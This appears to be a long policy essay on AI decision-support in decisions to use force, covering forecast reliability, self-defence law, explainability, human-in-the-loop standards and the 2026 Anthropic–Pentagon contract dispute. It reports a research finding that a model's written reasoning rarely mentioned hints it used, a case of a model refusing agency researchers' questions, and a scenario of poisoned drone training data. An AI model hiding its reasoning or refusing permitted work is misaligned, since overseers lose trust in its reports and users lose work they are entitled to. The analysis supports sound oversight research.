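The forecast helps most in showing that an attack is imminent. But a prime minister with 48 hours still has time to deliberate, and if a strike would work just as well tomorrow, today is not the last chance to act. The predicted event may also not meet the legal definition of an armed attack. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, held in 1986 that a mere border incident is not an armed attack. If the developers trained the system to count every cross-border shooting as an attack, a correct forecast of an "attack" may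 mean only a skirmish.

Judging necessity requires a different forecast. The system estimates what the neighbour will do, presumably if events continue as they usually have, but the adviser has to know what the neighbour would do if the prime minister telephoned, issued a public warning or put the air force on alert. If a warning would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, a strike is unnecessary even if the 90% was correct.

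Because the system gives no reasons for its forecast, the adviser also can't combine it with other evidence. Suppose analysts learn that the neighbour has sent no blood supplies to its field hospitals, which is ten times as likely if it is holding an exercise as if it is about to attack. If the forecast did not already take this into account, the odds of an attack fall from 9 to 1 (90%) to 9 to 10 (about 47%). If it did, the probability should stay at 90%, because adjusting it would count the same fact twice. The adviser cannot tell which figure is right, and the legal case for a strike may depend on it.

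A long record of accurate warnings would give a new warning some weight even if it came without reasons, since courts and doctors rely on instruments they can't explain. Nobody is known to have such a record for forecasts of war. The adviser should therefore treat the 90% forecast as a reason to look for evidence. If analysts then find missile crews fuelling their rockets and intercept an order to fire, the letter to the Security Council can rely on those facts, and it hardly matters that software prompted the search. If they find nothing, the government can still disperse its aircraft, open its shelters and call the neighbour, none of which requires a right of self-defence.

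### Putting the law into software

Deeks, Lubell and Murray expected states to use machine learning for more than warnings. One program might estimate whether means other than force would stop an attack. Another might recommend hitting a command centre instead of a missile base because that would end the attack more effectively. They also thought governments might copy the risk analysis that is routine in health care, where planners compare the harm from false alarms with the harm from missed cases. They doubted that senior officials considering force made this comparison in much detail.

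Such a comparison could improve a cabinet's thinking, but it is not a legal test. A 90% chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people means an expected loss of 9,000 lives, which makes a pre-emptive strike that kills 2,000 look like a good choice. The strike would still be unlawful if a public warning would have prevented the attack.

Deeks and colleagues are more doubtful about predicting attacks, partly because past cases are few and varied. Governments also threaten force without meaning to use it, and Deeks and colleagues cite Iraq's troop movements towards Kuwait in the 1990s as an example. Iraq massed troops near the border in July 1990 and invaded in August. In October 1994 it sent troops towards the border again, then withdrew them after the United States rushed forces to the region. A program trained on the 1990 case would have predicted an invasion in 1994. Nobody can say whether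 that prediction would have been wrong, because the American response may have prevented an invasion.

Programmers would also have to turn "necessary" and "proportionate" into precise instructions, although lawyers disagree about what both words require. Deeks and colleagues expect each state to train its system on historical examples that reflect its approach to self-defence. A government with a permissive view of the law would then get permissive advice, which might look like a neutral calculation. Other governments would have little reason to accept that advice, since their own systems could give the opposite answer.

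### When the machine is wrong

Deeks returned to the subject in 2025 with an article about systems that use force by mistake. In each of her three scenarios, State A has authorised armed underwater drones to defend it without prior human approval. Erskine and Miller list them as the "Flawed System", the "Poisoned System" and the "Competitive AI System".

In the "Flawed" scenario, the drones have passed the military's standard tests, but they mistake two of State B's warships for attackers and sink them. The ships were sailing lawfully through State A's waters. In the "Poisoned" scenario, State B has corrupted the data used to train the drones, which then fire at a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers and at a naval operations centre, both belonging to State C. In the "Competitive" scenario, State A's drones meet State B's and probe them with sonar. State B's drones jam the sonar, State A's drones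 fire warning shots, and State B's drones then sink State A's drones.

The Charter doesn't specify whether an honest mistake excuses a state. On one reading, a state that fires when nobody was attacking it has broken the law, however careful it was, a standard lawyers call strict liability. The main evidence for a more lenient reading comes from 1988, when the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack, and Britain, France, Germany and several others seemed to agree. In 1996 the United States agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting liability.

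Deeks tentatively concludes that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, and that the state that fired should have to prove it met this standard. Reasonable care would include sufficient training data and realistic tests. She would also require very high confidence in the system's performance, attempts by friendly hackers to break into it, and trials against a rival system. If governments think reasonable care does not require these extra checks, she suggests they adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that does.

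Under the reasonableness standard, State A might have an excuse for sinking the warships, although it would have to switch off the drones and retest them, and might still owe compensation. In the "Poisoned" scenario, if State B corrupted the data before State A finished its tests, State A is probably responsible, provided that reasonable security and testing would have prevented or revealed the problem. If State B hacked the drones after the tests, State A could plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. The plea fails if State A had assumed the risk, and some lawyers would say it did by deploying such drones at all. In the "Competitive" scenario, Deeks thinks neither state has a good excuse. An encounter between two navies' drones might have been a freak event in 2015, but it is now easy to foresee.

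The stricter standard comes close to strict liability. Deeks thinks State A would probably fail it in the "Flawed" scenario, because robust testing should have prevented the error. If an error is enough to show that the tests were inadequate, no state could meet the standard after an accident. Strict liability would be simpler and might discourage states from deploying these systems, but judging by the reactions in 1988, governments would probably resist it.

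Deeks presumes that the same rule would cover a state that used a decision-support system to initiate force. This may be too generous to governments. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar whose work she draws on, suggested tentatively that the law might excuse reasonable mistakes made when there is no time to deliberate. A captain who believes that an aircraft is attacking may have only minutes, but a prime minister with 48 hours can telephone the neighbour and look for other evidence. A mistake made without doing so is hard to call reasonable. After a false alarm, the state's defence would be weaker still if no official could explain what the 90% figure was based on.

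The strike would at least be easy to attribute to the state. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state is responsible only for what human beings do on its behalf. This makes attribution difficult when an operator had no real influence over an autonomous weapon, though she thinks the result can always be traced to other people's choices. When a prime minister takes a machine's advice and orders a strike, the order is clearly a human act.

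Boutin adds that a state can incur responsibility before anyone uses a system, if it develops or buys the system without ensuring that it complies with international law. Buying a forecasting system whose output cannot be explained may therefore raise legal questions as well as technical ones, although no treaty requires advice on war to be explainable. Boutin also points out that a state that has acted unlawfully must stop and, where appropriate, guarantee that it won't do the same again. The state would find that guarantee hard to keep if it could not find out why its system had been wrong.

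### Explaining the war in public

Legislators, allies and citizens also want reasons, and Deeks and colleagues predict that "We went to war because the computer told us to" will not satisfy them. Deeks and colleagues cite Israel's 2007 air strike on al-Kibar in Syria as an example of openness helping a state's case. The example is less clear than they suggest. Photographs of what American officials said was a nuclear reactor came out more than seven months after the strike, in Washington rather than Israel, and few governments had objected to the strike even before then.

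Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 is a better illustration. Powell, the US secretary of state, showed satellite pictures of vehicles at an Iraqi munitions site as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Council that the movements could just as easily have been routine. Powell was wrong and the war went ahead anyway, but Blix could answer his reasoning, which he could not have done if Powell had given only a 90% probability that Iraq was hiding the weapons.

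Governments kept intelligence secret long before AI, usually to protect their sources, but Deeks and colleagues point out that a state relying on machine learning may be unable to explain itself even if it wants to. Deeks calls the combination a "double black box", also the title of her 2025 book. The inner box is an AI system whose workings people cannot follow, and the outer box is the secret process in which officials use it.

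Secrecy and opaque AI systems do more damage together than separately. When a decision is only secret, some people can still check the reasons for it, such as ministers or members of a parliamentary committee with security clearance. If the reasons are also inside an opaque system, those people may find only a number. Everyone else then cannot tell whether the government has good reasons that it is keeping secret.

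Deeks and colleagues want systems to show the information behind an estimate, such as images of troop movements, signs of stockpiling and the neighbour's behaviour in similar circumstances. Leaders could then add what they know and notice what is missing. A language model will readily write such an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model reached its estimate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic included hints in questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model. When the model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. References to particular documents are more useful than a fluent account of the model's thinking, because people can check the documents regardless of how the model reached its answer.

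### Evidence where records are missing

*Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war* (2026), by the international relations scholar Sarah Logan, proposes a way to hold leaders to account without needing to understand the inner workings of AI systems. Western democracies rely on documents such as minutes of meetings to do this. The Truman presidential library, for example, holds more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. AI systems produce no such readable record of how they reach their outputs. Logan argues that international criminal courts also lack complete records but still decide who was responsible for atrocities, sometimes with the help of technology that the judges don't understand.

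She draws three principles from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the United Nations ran from 1993 to 2017. One is corroboration. When the tribunal tried the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić over the Srebrenica massacre, forensic evidence from mass graves mattered mainly because it agreed with survivors' accounts and aerial photographs. Another is contestability. In a later trial, the defence called experts to attack the DNA matching that had identified victims, but the judges concluded that their testimony strengthened the case that the matching was reliable.

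The third principle is authenticity, which means establishing that evidence comes from a source the court can trust. The United States supplied satellite images of disturbed earth on condition that nobody discussed in court how it had made them. The tribunal accepted the images because of where they came from, and left the defence to show they were unreliable.

For the 90% forecast, these principles would require separate evidence supporting it, an expert free to challenge the figure, and proof that it came from the approved system and that nobody had tampered with the data. They do not require anyone to understand the system's calculations.

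History offers some support for the approach. In October 1956 British, French and Israeli officials met secretly at Sèvres, near Paris, and agreed that Israel would attack Egypt so that Britain and France could intervene. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had his government's copy of the agreement destroyed, and told Parliament that there had been no foreknowledge of the attack. But Israel kept its copy, and several participants later described the meeting in their memoirs. The official British record was unreliable even though no AI was involved, and the truth came out through evidence from elsewhere.

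The comparison with DNA is too favourable to AI forecasts, however. Scientists can measure how often DNA matching fails by testing it on samples of known origin, but nobody can test forecasts of war this way on any scale. DNA from a grave also concerns a past event, whereas a forecast concerns a future one, and a pre-emptive strike may make it impossible to check. The satellite images are also a worrying precedent. They came from a government that was not on trial, whereas a state that cited its own system to justify its own war would be both the accused and the trusted source.

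The obvious alternative is to require records and explanations from the start. Logan is right that an AI system leaves no readable account of its calculations, but minutes don't record Truman's private reasoning either. Officials can keep a log of questions and answers, the data and the version of the system, and they can write down why they believed the result. These requirements apply before the decision, so they may deter a reckless one, while a tribunal's methods mostly come into use after people have been killed.

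Records can also disappear, stay classified for decades or flatter the people who wrote them, and Logan's principles are most useful then. But her principles need some records too, because an investigator cannot say that an intercepted message corroborates a forecast without knowing whether the system used that message to make it. Records are therefore the better starting point, with Logan's method as the fallback. Corroboration is also worth seeking before a strike, because the prime minister's analysts would then have looked for the missile crews.

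### Dependence on technology companies

Even if a government can explain its decision, others may doubt that the decision was its own. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) uses the title phrase to mean everything AI depends on: data, energy, computing capacity, connectivity and skilled workers. A few companies, most of them American, dominate much of this. By one estimate she cites, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the world market for cloud infrastructure. She argues that such companies can coerce, influence or reward governments that are considering force, especially those of smaller states. For instance, they could withdraw a service during a conflict or support a potential adversary.

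Companies sometimes withdraw services from armed forces. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people would approve of that decision, and it did not concern whether to start a war, but it shows that a supplier can judge what a state's military is doing and act on that judgement.

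The American government has more bargaining power, but it also depends on its suppliers. After Anthropic broke with the Pentagon, the department tried to label the company a "supply chain risk". Bechrakis reports in *Code of War* that a federal judge blocked this on 26 March 2026. US forces had reportedly used Claude in the strikes on Iran hours after the president banned it. The government apparently could not drop the company overnight, though nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic influenced the decision to attack.

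A government can depend on others and still make its own decision to go to war, as many have done with foreign weapons and allies' intelligence. Erskine and Miller argue that reliance on private systems begins to challenge the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force. How far it does so depends on what the company could change or withhold. Citizens would have good reason to doubt their government's independence if the supplier of the 90% forecast had altered the model a week earlier without telling the ministry, or had threatened to end the contract if ministers ignored its warnings. If the supplier refused to explain the figure because its methods were a trade secret, that would add a third black box to the two Deeks describes.

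None of this would help the state abroad. Hammond-Errey notes that the domestic political and constitutional conditions for using force do not matter under international law, so a prime minister who had ordered an unlawful strike could not defend it by pointing to the supplier.

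## What makes human judgement meaningful

The prime minister with the 90% forecast would still be the person who ordered the strike. Governments usually offer reassurance about AI by saying that a human decides, whatever the software produces. How reassuring that is depends on what the human can do besides agree with the software.

### In, on and out of the loop

Automated systems differ in what happens if the person in charge does nothing. Suppose software detects a cyber attack and could shut down the attacker's power grid in response. With a human in the loop, the software waits for an officer to authorise the counter-attack, so nothing happens if the officer doesn't respond. With a human on the loop, it warns the officer that it will strike back in 60 seconds, and does so unless the officer stops it. With humans out of the loop, it strikes back by itself. These arrangements correspond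 roughly to level 5, level 6 and levels 7 to 10 on the ten-level automation scale.

An officer in the loop must approve a strike before the software can launch it, so no strike is launched while the officer hesitates over whether a reported attack is real. With an officer on the loop, the software strikes unless the officer stops it, so hesitating for a minute over the same doubt lets the software attack another country.

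An AI decision-support system doesn't act, so any leader who uses one is in the loop. The phrase "in the loop" covers both a president who argues with advisers about a forecast for a week and one who signs the recommendation between two meetings. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) draws finer distinctions between people who only monitor a system, those who take a single step at the end, and those who interact with it throughout. It also argues that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

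Erskine and Miller add that it matters which humans are in the loop and whether they understand and can control it. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. They warn that a president could hold that authority and still merely endorse outputs that he can "neither understand nor effectively audit".

### A stricter test

No single author sets out a complete test of whether a leader's judgement is meaningful, but the literature on AI advice suggests five conditions.

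The leader needs time to deliberate. In a brief for Erskine's report, Renic recommends looking for the points in a decision at which people lose meaningful control. For him, control includes the inclination to reason about ethics as well as the ability to override the software. He suggests virtual-reality exercises in which researchers shorten the time available and observe how the quality of decisions changes. Only the time left after the advice arrives counts. If a crisis allows 48 hours and the staff spend 46 of them preparing the paper, the leader has two hours to consider it.

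The leader should get some information from sources other than the machine. A forecast, a map and a list of options from the same system count as one source. A call from an ambassador is a second source if the ambassador hasn't relied on the same forecast. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of civilian decision aids, reports that people made better decisions when they were free to consider additional information and override the recommendation. This was more feasible for people with experience of making such decisions without the software.

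For human judgement to be meaningful, at least one person involved in the decision must be competent to question the AI system's advice. Erskine and Miller cite Leins and Kaspersen, who write that no single human can understand and oversee complex AI systems. Nobody could meet a standard of competence that required this, so it seems fairer to expect that person to know what data the system was trained on, how often it has been wrong, and in which kinds of cases it tends to fail. Erskine wants leaders to be taught to regard the system's outputs as "data-driven guesses", which would at least prompt them to ask about these things.

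Leaders and advisers also need real freedom to reject a system's warning. An official who overrules a warning and turns out to be wrong will face an inquiry, whereas one who follows a false warning can blame the software. When everyone knows this, officials are only formally free to refuse. A leader can also lose this freedom to political pressure if someone leaks that the system predicted an attack and the leader did nothing.

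Lastly, the leader should be able to give their own reasons for a strike. One way to check is to set the machine's output aside and ask why the strike is still a good idea. Replying "The system's estimate is 90%" does not answer the question. A good answer would be "The system has been right in 40 of its last 45 warnings, and their missile crews are fuelling", because the leader has judged the evidence for trusting the system and added further evidence.

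A decision that meets these conditions is the leader's own, but it can still be wrong. Whether a human check improves a machine's accuracy is a separate question. Tony Blair had months to think about Iraq, reports from UN inspectors as well as his own agencies, and reasons he could defend at length. He would meet most of these conditions, but the weapons of mass destruction he cited as grounds for war did not exist.

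### Experts in the loop

Jenny Davis thinks it matters what the humans in the loop know. Her brief for Erskine's report compares three arrangements: full automation, "technicians in the loop", whose skills are mainly technical, and "experts in the loop", who know the subject of the decision. AI increases the volume of information, the speed of action and the scale of the effects. Davis argues that only experts in the subject can interpret that information and think seriously about the consequences. For example, a technician may know that a model is working normally but not that a general it classifies as a moderate was sacked last month.

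Davis would make high-ranking officers and intelligence specialists core decision-makers. They would have basic training in how AI works, keep their own subject knowledge current, and have that knowledge regularly assessed. She would also prohibit governments from automating decisions to resort to force.

The aircraft-identification experiments suggest that a human check helps only if the person can tell good advice from bad. But it is much harder to become expert at predicting whether a foreign government will fight than at recognising aircraft. The officials who misjudged Iraq in 2002 were experts, and when the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, he found that they could not beat simple statistical rules.

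Making experts "core decision-makers" also raises a democratic problem, because intelligence specialists, unlike presidents and prime ministers, are not elected. Davis's proposal works better if the experts have a guaranteed place in the discussion and the elected leader still decides. Even then, it mostly secures competence, and an expert with only two minutes and one screen can't do much more than a technician.

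### Decisions that would fail without AI

One objection to a test this strict is that many past decisions made without AI would fail it. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them with torpedoes. Within hours, their commander cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Johnson announced air strikes on television that night. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that the attack had never happened. Johnson had little time to decide, partly because he wanted to make the broadcast, and nearly all of his information came from confused sonar readings and misread intercepts.

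Leaders should be held to the same standard whether or not they use software. Johnson's decision fails the test for the same reasons that it was a bad decision. A government considering an AI system can use the test's conditions to compare whether leaders would have more time, better independent information and more freedom to refuse with the system or without it. Software might have improved Johnson's decision by tracing every report of a torpedo back to the same nervous sonar operators.

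The objection is stronger where a government can't wait. A country whose cities are already under attack must respond even if the conditions for deliberation are poor. That is a reason to treat a failure to meet those conditions differently depending on the decision. A leader who can't meet them should prefer steps that can be undone, such as dispersing aircraft or calling up reservists, and has a strong reason not to start a war. A leader whose country has been invaded needs much less deliberation to know that an attack has occurred.

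### Four hard cases

In 1983, sunlight reflected off high clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely report one American missile launch and then four more. As duty officer, Stanislav Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was genuine.

Petrov had only minutes, but he meets the other conditions fairly well. He was an engineer who knew that the system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. His main reason was his own judgement that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was free to reject the alarm, although the army later reprimanded him, officially for failing to keep his log. He said afterwards that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and had put the odds at about even.

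The Petrov case doesn't prove that a human in the loop prevents disaster, though people often cite it as proof. Petrov is famous because he was right, but his reasoning could have failed. He expected a real attack to involve more than a few missiles, and a small surprise strike aimed at the Soviet leadership might also have begun with a few. A more obedient officer would also have been in the loop, but might not have questioned the warning. Petrov knew the system's weaknesses and had an idea of how a real attack would look, and a government can try to give its officers both kinds of knowledge.

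A president who receives a nuclear warning is in a worse position. A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half of that. Detecting the launch, checking it and briefing the president use up much of the time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". In six minutes a president can choose from a prepared list of responses but can hardly form an independent view of whether the warning is true, and launching missiles in response to a false one would start a nuclear war.

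Better software might gain leaders a few minutes, but the pressure to decide quickly depends mainly on the weapons. A president whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether the missiles arrive, while one who fears losing the whole arsenal may feel unable to wait. In his brief for Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala recommends that governments limit AI-assisted warnings to certain uses, such as calculating evasive manoeuvres. A mobile missile launcher that moves because of a false alarm can return to its original position.

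Two conflicting AI assessments can help a leader by showing that the question is open and giving the leader a reason to ask what information each system used. Suppose the odds of an attack are even before one agency's software predicts an attack and another's predicts none. If each system is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the predictions cancel out and the odds are still even. If the first is right 90% of the time and the second 70%, the probability of attack is about 79%. To choose sensibly, the leader needs to know how reliable each system is.

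Merging assessments from different AI systems could hide disagreement between them. Erskine and Miller point out that a consolidated recommendation might be an amalgam of different AI outputs or their least common denominator. If one system puts the probability of an attack at 85% and another at 15%, an average of 50% suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced, when perhaps only one of them had access to an intercepted order to attack. Finding out would require intelligence agencies to compare their data, and American agencies are often reluctant to cooperate. A leader may also pick the assessment that suits them, in which case the reasons they give afterwards will not be the real ones.

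Nearly every head of government relies on summaries, so reading only a summary shouldn't automatically make a leader's judgement meaningless. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced an estimate of about 90 pages on Iraq's weapons. In an annex, the State Department's intelligence bureau called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". A White House official said the following year that President Bush had not read the whole document. But people wrote the estimate, so somebody knew what was in the annex and could have told him.

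If a language model condenses a 90-page document into one page for a leader and nobody else reads the full document, all the leader's information has passed through the model and nobody present can question it. The summary would be acceptable if an official who had read the full document sat beside the leader and was expected to speak up about what the summary left out.

### What governments have promised

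States have made several commitments about human control of decisions to use force, nearly all of them about nuclear weapons.

| Commitment | Made by | What it covers | Does it extend to the advice behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to the nuclear treaty review conference, 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | Use of nuclear weapons | Yes, to actions "critical to informing" it |
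| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 states | Use of nuclear weapons, with general principles for other military AI | Yes for nuclear weapons, only in general terms for anything else |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | The United States and China | Use of nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, December 2024 | The General Assembly | Military AI other than autonomous weapons | It contains no promise, only a request for views |

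The 2022 statement came from three of the five nuclear-armed states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The Blueprint came out of the second international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul. It repeats the three governments' language about nuclear weapons almost word for word, so many states without such weapons have also endorsed the principle. China did not endorse the Blueprint, which makes the understanding between Biden and Xi valuable, but that understanding concerns only the decision itself. Russia is not a party to any of these nuclear commitments.

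None of these promises is legally binding, and no outsider could verify them. They guarantee very little of what the stricter test requires. A government could keep them all while giving its president six minutes to decide, with one screen and no one to consult. An analyst could satisfy the words "critical to informing" just by forwarding a machine's output.

Resolution 79/239 asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on military AI from governments, international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers and companies. His June 2025 report summarised these views and listed existing and emerging proposals for rules. Erskine's project submitted its own policy briefs, which gave the UN detailed recommendations about AI and decisions to go to war. Agreement among states has become harder since then. At the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85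 countries attending endorsed the declaration. The United States and China did not endorse it.

### Is there a regulatory blind spot?

Erskine and Miller argue that international negotiators discuss AI weapons at length, but that limits on the use of AI in deciding whether to start a war "have rarely even made it onto the negotiating table". They cite the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, a 2023 General Assembly resolution on the same subject, and a US-led declaration on military AI that 51 countries had signed by November 2023. The declaration calls for legal reviews under international humanitarian law, which covers only the conduct of war.

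Several factors may explain why software that writes advice on the use of force has received little regulation. It isn't part of the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, even though its advice may start many such chains. It is often the same product that civilians use to write emails. Cabinets deliberate about war in secret, and states dislike limits on their internal decisions. Regulators may also find it hard to imagine a danger that is still mostly speculative.

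The claim is largely right about specific rules. The European Union's AI Act, one of the most detailed AI laws, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The nuclear commitments also leave a larger gap than it appears. Zala warns that conventional weapons such as precision missiles can threaten nuclear forces and make deterrence more fragile. A government could use an AI forecast to justify a conventional strike on an enemy's missile base without breaking any pledge about nuclear weapons, and the enemy might respond with a nuclear strike.

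International law still applies to these decisions. The UN Charter forbids an unjustified attack whether the leader relied on a chatbot or a general. Erskine and Miller slightly overstate how narrow the 2023 declaration is, because the State Department described military AI as including both weapons and decision-support systems for defence leaders. They do acknowledge recent progress. The Seoul Blueprint mentions the Charter and warns that AI could cause miscalculation and lower the threshold for conflict, and resolution 79/239 deliberately covers more than autonomous weapons.

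"Blind spot" may also be too kind, since it implies that governments haven't noticed the problem. Conferences and reports could fix an oversight, but they will achieve little if governments have noticed and don't want anyone limiting what a president may read before ordering an attack. Both explanations are probably true, to degrees that vary between governments. Erskine proposes that states draft "supplementary responsibilities of restraint", which would say how they may use AI advice when judging whether to go to war. Other governments couldn't check whether a cabinet had complied, so these rules would depend mostly on domestic enforcement.

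### Limits set by contract

A company can also use contracts to try to limit what governments do with its AI. These limits can lead to disputes, as they did between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

In January 2026 the department asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), named them in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* as mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons, for which he said current models were not reliable enough. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement.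 If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing less about these uses than about who would make the final decision on them.

On 27 February and 3 March the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. It won in California, where the judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Her August ruling found that the designation was invalid under the first law and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*,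 2026).

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California case depended on the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model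 after delivering it. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

The exclusion under the second law therefore stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

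Advice on starting wars was never in dispute. In his February statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and operational planning among the uses Anthropic already supported. An aide who asked Claude whether the president should attack another country would have fallen under neither of Anthropic's exceptions. In March, Amodei added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that no private company should be involved in operational decision-making. Accounts conflict on how far Anthropic kept to this. Amodei had written that the company never objected to particular operations, but Steptoe reports that the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

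The dispute suggests that contractual limits are fragile when the customer is a powerful government. The government stopped buying from Anthropic and pressured others to do the same. This was costly for the company, and the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI within days of the break. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) goes too far, however, in concluding that governments can simply seize the property of companies that object, since the government threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic but did not use them.

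A clause forbidding advice on war would be even harder to defend. Writing for a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that suppliers create uncertainty for the armed forces when they reserve control over lawful military uses. This objection is stronger for advice on war than for surveillance or weapons, because deciding whether to go to war is the job of elected leaders. A company also could not easily enforce the clause, since it would have to know what officials were typing on classified networks.

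Contracts may be more useful when the government makes the demands. In her brief for Erskine's report, Deeks recommends that defence departments require suppliers to disclose their data, training methods and the known limitations of their systems. An adviser who had read that disclosure before a crisis would be much better able to question a forecast during one.

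## Safeguards inside government

Advisers who read a supplier's disclosure before a crisis still have to understand it and get someone to listen to them. In his brief for Erskine's report, Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies security policy at the University of Tokyo, argues that the effort to train better AI models is overshadowing the training of the people who use them. He wants governments to teach leaders and analysts about AI, assign someone to challenge its output, and organize their institutions so that objections reach the person who decides. These measures depend on each other, because an analyst who spots a bad forecast can do little about it in an office that punishes people for speaking up.

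### Teaching leaders and analysts

Heng defines AI literacy as the ability to understand the basic techniques and concepts behind AI products. It addresses overreliance caused by not knowing how a system can fail. Analysts need more of it than leaders do, and Heng wants them to learn accuracy, precision and recall, the standard measures of a system's performance.

The imaginary warning system has a recall of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of attacks. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is only 4.5% in calm times. Its accuracy, the share of all weeks it classifies correctly, is 98%, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. A seller could truthfully quote any of these figures, so although a minister doesn't need to know the formulas, somebody in the room should know to ask for the precision.

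Leaders rarely have time for courses. Heng cites a survey in which 58% of executives had never been trained in AI, and he suggests games and fiction as more appealing ways to teach leaders. In one existing game, *Intelligence Rising*, players act as presidents and defence secretaries of the United States and China and decide how to use AI. Heng thinks designers could adapt it to decisions about using force. Organisers could also plant a false forecast in a game and show the players afterwards who followed it, which would probably be more memorable than a lecture on automation bias.

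Experiments on training are moderately encouraging. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a computer's wrong instructions in a simulated flight. The training did not help them notice problems that the computer had failed to report. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second official to check the screen may achieve less than governments expect.

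In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on evaluating AI answers critically. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Part of that gap comes from the loss of good advice. Without an untrained group, the trial can't show how much the course helped, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not make the doctors immune to such errors.

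Training in forecasting has a better record. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a course of less than an hour in probabilistic reasoning made volunteers 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained volunteers at forecasting world events. The British government has run a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in which 1,300 civil servants answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. If a ministry entered its AI system in the same tournament, it could compare the system's accuracy with its staff's, at least on questions resolved within a year or two.

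Heng accepts that AI literacy training can fail. Analysts may come back overconfident or complacent, the course may be out of date within months, and managers may not release busy staff for refreshers. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a moderate background in AI switched to its answers more often than people with almost none. A half-day course might therefore leave ministers with just enough knowledge to defer to AI more than they did before.

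### Changing how the advice arrives

A government can also change what people see and when. The simplest method is to have advisers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This addresses anchoring and leaves a record of who changed their mind. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of forcing people to think during a task about healthier meals. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced overreliance more than showing an explanation did. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, which suggests that busy ministers would soon find ways to avoid them.

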